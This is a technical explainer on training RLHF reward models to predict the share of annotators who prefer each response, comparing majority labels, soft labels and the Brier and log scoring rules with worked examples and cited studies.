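# Calibrating reward models to annotator disagreement with proper scoring rules

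## What a reward model learns when annotators disagree

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers build one by showing people two responses to the same prompt, recording which they prefer, and fitting the model to many such choices. They then use the scores to train the policy, which is the language model that users talk to, or to select among its outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

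Annotators, the people who compare responses, often disagree. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, preference data are not ground truth as answers to mathematics problems are. Annotators judge under particular instructions, in a cultural context, and often with little time, and two reasonable annotators may prefer different responses. A reward model can learn to predict what share of annotators prefer each response, as well as which one the majority prefers. The main tools for training it to do this are proper scoring rules, which statisticians developed to evaluate probability forecasts.

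### One pair, ten annotators

MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, includes the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses it to illustrate disagreement over length. One response (A) answers in 53 words that it depends on the person, and the other (B) discusses factors to consider in 356 words. In a hypothetical comparison by ten annotators, seven prefer A.

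Many datasets would record these ten votes as a single entry, "A wins". The entry would be the same if all ten annotators had preferred A, or only six. It omits the three annotators who wanted the longer answer, and with them any sign that a developer might want the policy to respond to this prompt by asking how much detail the user would like.

### From comparisons to a score, and from scores to a policy

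*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and train the reward model on them, and finally optimise the instruction-following model against the reward model's scores. The reward model usually starts from the instruction-following model, with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single score r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y.

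Annotators supply choices, however, and not scores. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every item a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. If each strength is e raised to the power of the score, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

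The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the two scores. A margin of 0 gives 50%, 0.85 gives 70%, 2 gives 88%, and 5 gives more than 99%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single reward score has no intrinsic meaning as a probability.

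Training minimises the following loss over all recorded pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The dataset records only "A wins" for the necklace pair, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.36 at a margin of 0.85 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. Only the other pairs in the dataset and the limits of training can keep the model's prediction at 70%.

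Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and recorded the probability that each reward model gave to the response it favoured. After training on MultiPref's majority verdicts, that probability averaged 0.786 on pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice and 0.798 on pairs where annotators had disagreed, so the model was, if anything, slightly more confident on the disputed pairs. Training on every individual vote lowered the averages to 0.669 and 0.663, which reduced confidence on both kinds of pair but distinguished them no better. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, training on individual votes gave 0.718 and 0.678, a small gap in the right direction. The experiments covered models of one size and a few hundred test pairs, but they show that keeping the individual votes doesn't solve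 the problem by itself.

The effect of the scores depends on how developers use them. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so A beats B whether the margin is 0.85 or 5. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy to make its high-scoring responses more likely, and the size of the scores matters too. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as preference collapse, in which optimisation amplifies majority views and the policy's responses become less varied. For example, if seven in ten people prefer the short answer, the policy learns to give it nearly every time.

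### The annotator distribution

The "A wins" entry discards the annotator distribution, which is the share of a stated population of annotators who would give each judgement on an item. For a pair of responses, a single number is enough to describe this distribution, and it is usually written p*. Halpern and colleagues define p* as the true fraction of annotators who prefer one response to the other in a given context. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) define it equivalently as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer that response. They study judge models, which are language models that compare two responses and state a verdict or a probability, but the target is the same.

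By definition, p* depends on the population. If seven in ten of a company's contractors prefer A, but only four in ten of its customers do, then p* is 0.7 for the contractors and 0.4 for the customers. A reward model that has learned the contractors' value perfectly is still wrong about the customers, and changing the scoring rule will not correct this.

Nobody observes p* directly. Developers only have the vote, which here is seven out of ten. When they train on the observed share, 0.7, instead of the majority verdict, that share is called a soft label. Ten other annotators from the same population could easily have split six to four, so a soft label is a noisy estimate of p*.

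An item is contested if a substantial share of annotators would judge it each way, but what counts as substantial is a matter of choice. Li and colleagues call a 50/50 split contentious and an 80/20 split clear but not unanimous. Zhang and colleagues applied a looser test, which excludes pairs with only slight preferences and classifies 39% of MultiPref as contested.

All of this assumes that a vote expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that it often doesn't. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. In their own analysis of annotation data, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that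 people probably have stable preferences in many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response. The doubt is greatest for value-laden questions, where a reward model might match p* exactly and still have learned how people respond to an annotation form rather than what they value.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a reward model forecasts 0.7 for the necklace pair. That forecast could be reasonable in two different situations. In the first, the training data contained many similar pairs, and people reliably split about seven to three on them. In the second, the training data contained no similar pairs, and the evidence makes it 70% likely that nearly everyone prefers A and 30% likely that nearly everyone prefers B. Statisticians call the uncertainty in the first case aleatoric (people differ) and in the second epistemic (the model lacks information about what people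 think).

A 0.7 probability that a random annotator picks A can mean that people split seven to three, or that everyone agrees and there is a 70% chance they all prefer A. A single vote can't distinguish these cases, but two votes on the same pair begin to. Two independent annotators agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) if people are split, and always agree if the population is unanimous. Collecting more votes reduces the model's uncertainty about what people prefer, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement between them.

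### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, among items given forecast q, a share q turn out positive. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses the standard example of rain, where about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast should be wet. For a reward model, the forecast is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response, and the outcome is the annotator's choice.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the forecasts into groups, or bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed share, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of items in it. Here are invented figures for 40 pairs with one vote each:

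| Forecast for the first response | Pairs | Votes for it | Observed share | Gap | Gap × share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.075. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of 0.

Measured calibration depends heavily on which outcome a forecast is compared with. The common version of ECE in machine learning compares a model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is correct, and "correct" usually means that it matches the majority. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that this measure can penalize a model for predicting disagreement accurately. The paper used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 annotators per item judged how one sentence bears on the truth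 of another, on items where earlier annotators had split. It scored an oracle that outputs the exact vote shares. The oracle's top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree, and ECE counts the difference as error. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model that the researchers had trained on the task.

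Using individual votes as the outcome fixes that fault but leaves others. If 70% of all votes in a dataset go to the first response, a model that forecasts 0.7 for every pair has an ECE of 0, even though it doesn't distinguish between pairs. Suppose a hundred pairs all receive the forecast 0.7. The model is calibrated if people split seven to three on each pair. It is also calibrated if everyone prefers the first response on 70 of the pairs and the second on the other 30, although it is then wrong about p* on every pair. Because calibration is a property of groups of forecasts, Baan and colleagues argue for comparing each forecast with the vote shares on its own item. The two measures can improve by very different amounts. When Baan and colleagues rescaled RoBERTa's outputs with a standard correction, ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the human vote shares fell only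 from 0.26 to 0.22.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is in. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The two in general use for yes-or-no outcomes are these, with q for the forecast and y for the outcome (1 if the annotator preferred A, 0 if not):

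Brier score = (q − y)²

Log score = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score, and both are strictly proper. Over the ten necklace votes, a forecast of 0.7 earns an average Brier score of 0.21, against 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.30 for certainty that A wins. Both scores have long been used in practice. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting tournament Good Judgement Open ranks its participants by the Brier score and Metaculus by the log score. Both also work as training losses, because minimising the average score over a dataset pushes a model's probabilities towards those in the data (*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, 2026).

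The ordinary reward model is, in effect, already trained with a proper scoring rule, because the log score is the Bradley-Terry loss when y is 1 and q is the sigmoid of the margin. The problem on contested items is that developers have been scoring the wrong outcome. When the outcome is the majority verdict, the truthful forecast is the probability that a majority of annotators prefers A. If 70% of the population prefers A, that probability is close to 1 for any large panel.

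### What remains to be settled

The definition of a proper scoring rule guarantees that a reward model trained with the Brier or log score will learn the right probability for each pair, but only if the model can express that probability and has enough data to find it. In practice, the learned probability may be wrong when each pair has only a handful of votes, or when a second training objective widens the margin.

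Even before any experiment, there is some reason to doubt that a correct probability shows the model has learned what divides people. Halpern and colleagues point out that once a dataset drops the annotators' identities, infinitely many different mixtures of individual preferences fit the same values of p*. A reward model could forecast 0.7 for the necklace pair because one response is nearly seven times as long as the other and people differ over length. It could also forecast 0.7 because questions about gifts tended to split seven to three in its training data. Either way, it gets the same Brier score on this pair, and the two methods would give different forecasts only on a gift question where the two responses are equally long.

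## Turning votes into a training target

Before choosing between the Brier and log scores, a developer has to decide whether the reward model's forecasts should match the majority verdict, the individual votes, or the share of votes for each response. The decision depends partly on why annotators disagree. If three of the ten annotators prefer the longer necklace answer because they like detail, their votes are information about p*, but if they overlooked a mistake in it, the majority verdict may be a better guide to what people want.

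### How often annotators disagree, and why

In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair and could declare a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, treating a one-point difference as slight and a larger one as significant. Under the same test, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are contested. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded the pairs with high disagreement.

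To find out what people disagreed about, the researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes:

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
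| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. An underspecified prompt has more than one reasonable reading. For example, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it imitated the server's command prompt.

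Three of the researchers independently coded 50 more pairs from each dataset to test whether they would assign the same causes of disagreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives credit for partial overlap, was 0.68 and 0.62. The researchers agreed moderately about why annotators disagreed, so the smaller frequencies are rough. Still, errors contribute to at most a quarter of the cases, and in most of the others, taking the majority vote discards a real difference in what people want.

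### What a handful of votes can show

How closely a soft label matches p* depends on the number of votes. If p* is 0.7, a single vote is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and its variance is p*(1 − p*), or 0.21. Averaging m independent votes divides this variance by m:

| Votes on the pair | Variance of the share | Standard deviation | Chance that all votes agree | Average observed disagreement |
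|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.168 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.14 | 3% | 0.189 |

If 70% of the population prefers one response, even ten votes give it a share between 0.6 and 0.8 only about 70% of the time. With four votes, as in MultiPref, such a pair gets a unanimous vote about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴, ignoring ties). Some of the pairs outside the 39% are therefore probably contested too.

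The last column of the table shows a different problem. The natural measure of disagreement on a pair is s(1 − s), where s is the observed share. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.25 if people split evenly. The average of s² is larger than p*² by exactly the variance of s, and so:

average of s(1 − s) = p*(1 − p*) × (1 − 1/m)

The soft label s is right on average for any number of votes m, but the observed disagreement, s(1 − s), is on average too low by a third with three votes and by a fifth with five. A model trained to predict s(1 − s) on HelpSteer2 would therefore learn to underestimate disagreement, especially on pairs with fewer votes. Multiplying by m/(m − 1) removes the bias if there are at least two votes. For seven votes out of ten, this raises the estimate from 0.21 to 0.233. No correction is possible for a single vote, because the observed disagreement is then always zero.

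### Separate votes or their average

A developer with several votes per pair can train on each vote separately or on the soft label. For the Brier score, the average over the separate votes is:

(1/m) Σ (q − yᵢ)² = (q − s)² + s(1 − s)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast q, so both methods give the same gradient, which moves q towards s. For the log score, the average over the separate votes is −[s log q + (1 − s) log(1 − q)], which is the soft-label loss.

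Training on separate votes differs from training on one soft label per pair only in how much each pair counts. With separate votes, a HelpSteer2 pair with five votes has five-thirds the weight of a pair with three. With soft labels, the pairs have equal weight unless the developer multiplies each loss by the number of votes. Apart from this weighting, switching to soft labels can't fix a reward model that failed to distinguish contested pairs when it learned from individual votes. Zhang and colleagues' models failed in this way on MultiPref.

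The same algebra applies to pairs with a single vote. The expected Brier score of a forecast q is (q − p*)² + p*(1 − p*), which is lowest when q = p*. One vote isn't enough to determine a pair's p*, but a model can still learn it if similar pairs have similar values.

### More pairs or more votes per pair

*Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) assumes that a dataset's cost is proportional to its number of labels. On this assumption, a developer with a budget for 1,000 votes could collect one vote on each of 1,000 pairs or ten on each of 100.

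Suppose she wants to learn how people split on questions about gifts, where p* has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs. One vote on each of 1,000 pairs gives a standard error of 0.014 for the average, while ten votes on each of 100 pairs give 0.024. The ten votes on one pair all depend on that pair's p*, so they reduce the error less than ten votes on different pairs would.

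Experiments on other kinds of labels gave similar results. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used a simulation to compare spreading a fixed number of votes over many items with concentrating them on a few. Spreading them gave better predictions of the annotators' judgements in all 15 budget settings, significantly so in 14. Extra votes on the same item still helped, but by less each time. On IEMOCAP, a dataset of emotional speech, the first additional vote improved the log score by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. These were judgements of emotion, not comparisons of responses, and the paper doesn't claim that the result holds universally. Li and colleagues gave judge models either 50,000 prompts with one vote each or 5,000 with ten each, but they trained the two groups by different methods, so the effect of the allocation is hard to isolate.

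The argument for spreading votes applies to training data, but a test set needs several votes per pair so that the developer can compare each forecast with that pair's vote share. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* proposes distributing labels unevenly, with several on some items and one or none on others. A developer could follow this by collecting one vote per pair for training and ten or more per pair for testing.

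### When single outcomes fail

A target that is right on average can still be too noisy to learn from. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to estimate a team's chance of winning an American football game from the state of play. Each game has only one result, much as each pair in many preference datasets has only one vote. Training failed when they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for a good Brier score against that result.

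They attribute the failure to two causes. A single game's result was a noisy target, and the updates corrupted the reasoning that the model wrote before its forecast. They replaced the result with an empirical win rate, estimated from past games in the same state, and stopped the updates from affecting the reasoning. In one version, the model forecast without any reasoning. This model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model without special training, although the frontier model and a simple statistical table reached the same Brier score. Because the successful method differed from the failed one in two ways, the comparison doesn't show how much of the failure came from noise.

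Training on single outcomes can work. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 110,000 forecasting questions with one outcome each. Its reward was also the negative Brier score, and it reached a Brier score of 0.193 and an ECE of 0.042. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that rewards from single outcomes have high variance, and that using market prices instead removes some of this variance but adds bias. It also warns that a model may learn to write reasoning that rationalises whatever happened. Both problems apply to a judge model that reasons before giving a probability and learns by reinforcement. They affect an ordinary reward model less, because it writes no reasoning and learns by minimising the loss directly.

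The bias matters for anyone who wants to adapt the empirical win rate to preferences. This would mean pooling the votes on similar pairs, so that every question about gifts gets the average split for gift questions as its target. Pooling would reduce the noise, but it would also build the topic's average disagreement into the training data, so the model would not be trained to recognize that people differ over length.

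### Annotators who use the scale differently

Another difficulty is that averaging ratings can hide disagreement. Suppose one annotator gives the two necklace answers 90 and 50 out of 100, and another gives them 60 and 70. They disagree about which answer is better, but the average scores, 75 and 60, favor the first answer because the first annotator uses more of the scale.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for such habits after training the reward model. For each rater j, he fits a straight line from the reward model's score r to the rater's own score:

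rating = αⱼ r + βⱼ + error

The slope αⱼ describes how strongly the rater's scores respond to the reward, and the offset βⱼ describes how high the scores are in general. A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so Raj moves each slope towards the population average. The rater's own estimate gets the weight τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of true slopes across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. If τ² is 1 and V is 3, the rater's own slope gets a weight of one quarter and the average gets three quarters. Raj adjusts the offsets in the same way.

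Raj tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 1,394 raters from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people in 75 countries rated from 0 to 100. The root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error in points, was 25.52 when all raters shared one line, 23.73 when each had their own, and 23.33 with the adjustment, which is 8.58% lower than with a shared line. Most of the gain came from the offsets, since most of it remained when he shuffled the reward scores. The method didn't transfer reliably. When Raj trained reward models on coherence scores, the method made predictions worse on two of three Llama models, but training on verbosity scores restored the gain.

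The correction has limited benefit for p*. An offset cancels out when the same person rates both responses, and a positive slope can't change their order, so accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with either the shared line or the adjusted ones. The correction helps if the training target averages raw ratings or depends on how far apart they are. A developer who only needs the share of people preferring each response can avoid the problem by converting each person's ratings into a vote before averaging.

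### Votes from a language model

Collecting ten human votes on every pair is expensive, and some researchers ask a language model for them instead. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, started from datasets with one human choice per pair and sampled ten more judgements from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They turned these into a number m between 0 (the judgements split evenly) and 1 (all ten agree), and trained a small reward model with this loss:

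loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

The loss requires a larger margin when the simulated votes agree. The researchers then tested the model on 150 pairs, for which three people had estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On pairs from the same datasets as the training data, the correlation between the model's forecasts and these estimates rose slightly, from 0.734 to 0.749. On 50 pairs from two other datasets, it rose from 0.377 to 0.488. These samples are small, and the estimates are only three people's guesses about what others would prefer.

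This loss also isn't a proper scoring rule for p*. If people split seven to three on a pair and the simulated votes do too, m is 0.4 and the loss is lowest when the model forecasts about 0.74, so the model would be overconfident even with perfect simulated votes. Using the simulated share as a soft label would avoid that, but would train the reward model to match the language model's distribution. Sampling a thousand judgements instead of ten would estimate this distribution more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to the human one. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on whether language models can reproduce the variety of human preferences, and that synthetic votes may misrepresent groups of users. They describe several human judgements per pair as the gold standard.

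### Whose votes, and on what question

Human votes can also misrepresent users if the annotators are a different mix of people. Suppose two thirds of the annotators belong to a group in which 80% prefer response A, and the rest belong to a group in which 50% do. The expected share of votes for A is 0.7. If the two groups are equally common among users, the right target is 0.65. A developer can reweight the votes to correct this, but only if the dataset records who cast them and the recorded groups account for the difference in preferences between annotators and users.

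Even in a representative sample, the overall vote split can differ widely from the split within each group. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that asked young Malaysians whether to keep privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) or treat all races and religions equally. The national split was 49% to 48%, but 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A reward model trained on a target near 0.5 would be calibrated for the country as a whole but wrong about both groups.

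The training target also depends on the question annotators answer. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses as acceptable or unacceptable instead of choosing a winner. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Three participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts, a majority judged at least two responses acceptable. A dataset that records only the winner would not show that other responses were also acceptable.

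That percentage is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgement had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. The study does show that people often find several responses acceptable, which a vote between two responses can't record. If seven out of ten annotators prefer the short necklace answer, p* is the same whether all ten would be content with either answer or the other three find the short one useless.

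### Whether votes are worth matching

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target, and that treating it as a noisy measurement of one true label is a mistake. They trained small classifiers on three datasets, once with majority labels and once with soft labels. They then compared the predictions with the human distribution using the KL divergence, which is the amount by which a forecast's expected log score exceeds the lowest possible one:

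| Dataset | Labels per item | KL with majority labels | KL with soft labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10H, a subset (images) | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |

The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but the three reductions in the table average 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and didn't change significantly on the other two datasets. Soft labels also made the classifiers more uncertain where people disagreed, but the correlation remained weak on ChaosNLI, rising from 0.13 to 0.28. None of the classifiers was a reward model, and the researchers trained only a small classification layer on top of fixed representations of the text or image.

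Ghafouri and colleagues question whether the distribution of votes should be the training target. In PRISM, one annotator saw the same greeting and the same friendly reply three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical prompt and response differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes (the person had no opinion to report) and 14 as constructed preferences (the person formed one on the spot). In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, they compared prompts that had equivalent meanings but different wording, and 16.7% of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

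Random votes can distort p* without being detectable from the vote share. If a third of annotators choose at random and 80% of the others prefer A, the expected share is 0.7, the same as in a population where everyone has a firm view and 70% prefer A. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because about one vote in six would change in the first population (half of the random third) and none in the second.

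Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so we can't use the 25 non-attitudes among them to estimate how common non-attitudes are across all votes. The evidence also consists of ratings rather than votes, and someone who rates a response 60 one day and 80 the next may still prefer it to the alternative both times.

Defenders of soft labels reasonably reply that variation within a person can also be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They say an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which can be a defensible training target. But they object to treating it the same way as a response that reflects no preference, or one that depends on the wording or order of the options. They also argue that a better noise model wouldn't be enough, because the errors don't cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half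 of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. This gap may partly be an artefact, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Majority voting doesn't filter out empty votes, because they count towards the majority too. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues propose collecting several labels per item by default, and they regard the current scarcity of such data as a convention the field could change. Using more annotators would give a more accurate estimate of the vote share, but it wouldn't identify which votes express a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking this by showing some items to the same annotator twice, and they suggest that a small subset would give a useful signal. They haven't yet tested whether removing or downweighting inconsistent votes produces a better reward model.

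## Choosing between the Brier score and the log score

After choosing which votes to train on, a developer needs a score for comparing them with the reward model's forecast q. The Brier and log scores have the same best forecast, p*, but they differ in how heavily they penalize a wrong forecast and how fast training corrects it. These differences matter because no reward model reaches p* exactly on every pair.

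### Why p* is the best forecast under both scores

A randomly chosen annotator prefers response A with probability p*. The Brier score is then (1 − q)² with probability p* and q² otherwise, which leads to the expected value given earlier:

p*(1 − q)² + (1 − p*)q² = q² − 2p*q + p* = (q − p*)² + p*(1 − p*)

The forecast affects only the first term on the right, (q − p*)², which is zero at q = p* and positive everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The remaining term, p*(1 − p*), is the expected loss due to annotator disagreement, which remains even when q = p*.

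The expected log score is −p* log q − (1 − p*) log(1 − q). Its slope, as q changes, is:

(q − p*) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is negative below p* and positive above it, so the expected score has a single lowest point at q = p*, and the log score is strictly proper too. Subtracting the value at that point gives the expected excess loss:

p* log(p*/q) + (1 − p*) log((1 − p*)/(1 − q))

This is the formula for the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence.

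Some natural-looking scores fail this test. Suppose a developer rewards the model with the probability it gave to whichever response the annotator chose. For the necklace pair, with p* at 0.7, the expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, so the model earns the most reward by predicting that everyone prefers the short answer.

### What a wrong forecast costs

The following table gives the expected excess loss on a pair where p* is 0.7:

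| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.082 |
| 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 0.084 | 0.778 |
| 0.999 | 0.089 | 1.462 |
| 1 | 0.090 | infinite |

When p* is 0.7, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same excess Brier score because both are 0.2 away from p*, but the excess log score for 0.9 is almost twice that for 0.5. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 roughly doubles the excess Brier score but multiplies the excess log score by five. A developer who mainly fears that the reward model will present a contested pair as settled might therefore prefer the log score.

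The log score has a less obvious drawback for the same developer. The slope of either expected score is (q − p*) times a weight. The weight is always 2 for the Brier score, but for the log score it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at a forecast of 0.5, 11 at 0.9 and 101 at 0.99. The log score therefore penalises small errors on nearly unanimous pairs heavily. Forecasting 0.99 where p* is 0.95 raises the expected log score by 0.041 above its minimum, about twice as much as forecasting 0.6 where p* is 0.7. Under the Brier score, the first error adds 0.0016 and the second 0.01. If a model can't fit every pair, training with the log score will favour distinguishing 95% agreement from 99% over distinguishing a 60/40 split from a 70/30 one.

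### Gradients through the sigmoid

A Bradley-Terry reward model changes q only through the margin z. A small change in z changes q by q(1 − q) times as much. Multiplying the two slopes by this factor gives the gradients on the margin, averaged over annotators:

Log score: q − p*

Brier score: 2(q − p*)q(1 − q)

For a single vote, y replaces p*. On the pair where p* is 0.7, the gradients are:

| Forecast | Margin | Log gradient | Brier gradient |
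|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.29 | 0.0057 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.299 | 0.0006 |

A worse forecast always produces a stronger correction under the log score, but under the Brier score the correction nearly disappears as the forecast approaches certainty. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so changing the margin slightly barely changes q. A forecast in this flat region is called saturated. If the margin were a free number and each training step subtracted the gradient from it, lowering the forecast from 0.999 to 0.9 would take about 17 steps with the log score and about 1,700 with the Brier score.

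In a real reward model, all pairs share the same weights, so training on other pairs can also move a saturated forecast. Increasing the learning rate is a poor way to speed up saturated forecasts because it enlarges the updates for every pair, including those whose forecasts were already moving fast enough.

The Brier score's slow correction is sometimes an advantage. If the forecast is 0.99 and one annotator votes the other way, the gradient from that vote is 0.99 under the log score and 0.02 under the Brier score. The smaller gradient is better if the annotator clicked the wrong button, because the mistake barely changes the model. But if the vote is the first sign that people disagree, a Brier-trained model will need many more such votes to correct its forecast.

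The gradient of the log score with respect to the reward margin also never exceeds 1 in magnitude, even though the score has no upper limit. A single surprising vote therefore can't produce an enormous update when a developer trains a reward model directly on votes.

### Clipping

A forecast of exactly 1 has an infinite log score if the annotator chooses the other response. Ordinary reward models can avoid this problem because software can compute the loss on a chosen response from the margin z as log(1 + e^(−z)), without first rounding q to 1. But judge models that write their forecast as text may write "1.0", so developers clip the forecast, replacing anything below a small number ε with ε and anything above 1 − ε with 1 − ε.

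Li and colleagues set ε to 0.001 when training judge models. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the same value in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, a study of language models that forecast news events. With this value, the worst possible log score is 6.9.

Li and colleagues prove that the best clipped forecast is p* if p* lies between ε and 1 − ε, and otherwise the nearer limit. With ε at 0.001, clipping doesn't change the optimum for any contested pair. If p* is 0.9995, every forecast from 0.999 to 1 earns the same score, so the score isn't strictly proper there, but this hardly matters for a reward model. But with ε at 0.05, a pair on which one annotator in twenty dissents would have the same best clipped forecast as a unanimous pair.

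Clipping is more dangerous when a reward model is trained by gradient descent. The loss is flat beyond the clipping limit, so a forecast of 0.9999 on a contested pair would receive no correction. Clipping would therefore remove the log score's main advantage over the Brier score in the cases where that advantage is greatest.

### Using a score as a reward

Judge models that write a probability are usually trained with reinforcement learning. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model produces several answers to the same question, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The updates depend on the differences between rewards in a group, and no gradient passes from the score through a sigmoid.

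Suppose a group contains forecasts of 0.9 and 0.99, and the annotator picks the other response. If the reward is the negative log score, the forecasts earn −2.3 and −4.6, a difference of 2.3. If it is the negative Brier score, they earn −0.81 and −0.98, a difference of 0.17. The log score's large penalties for confident mistakes therefore affect the update in full, and a few surprising votes can dominate a batch. If every answer in the group gives the same forecast, the rewards are equal under either score and the model learns nothing from that question.

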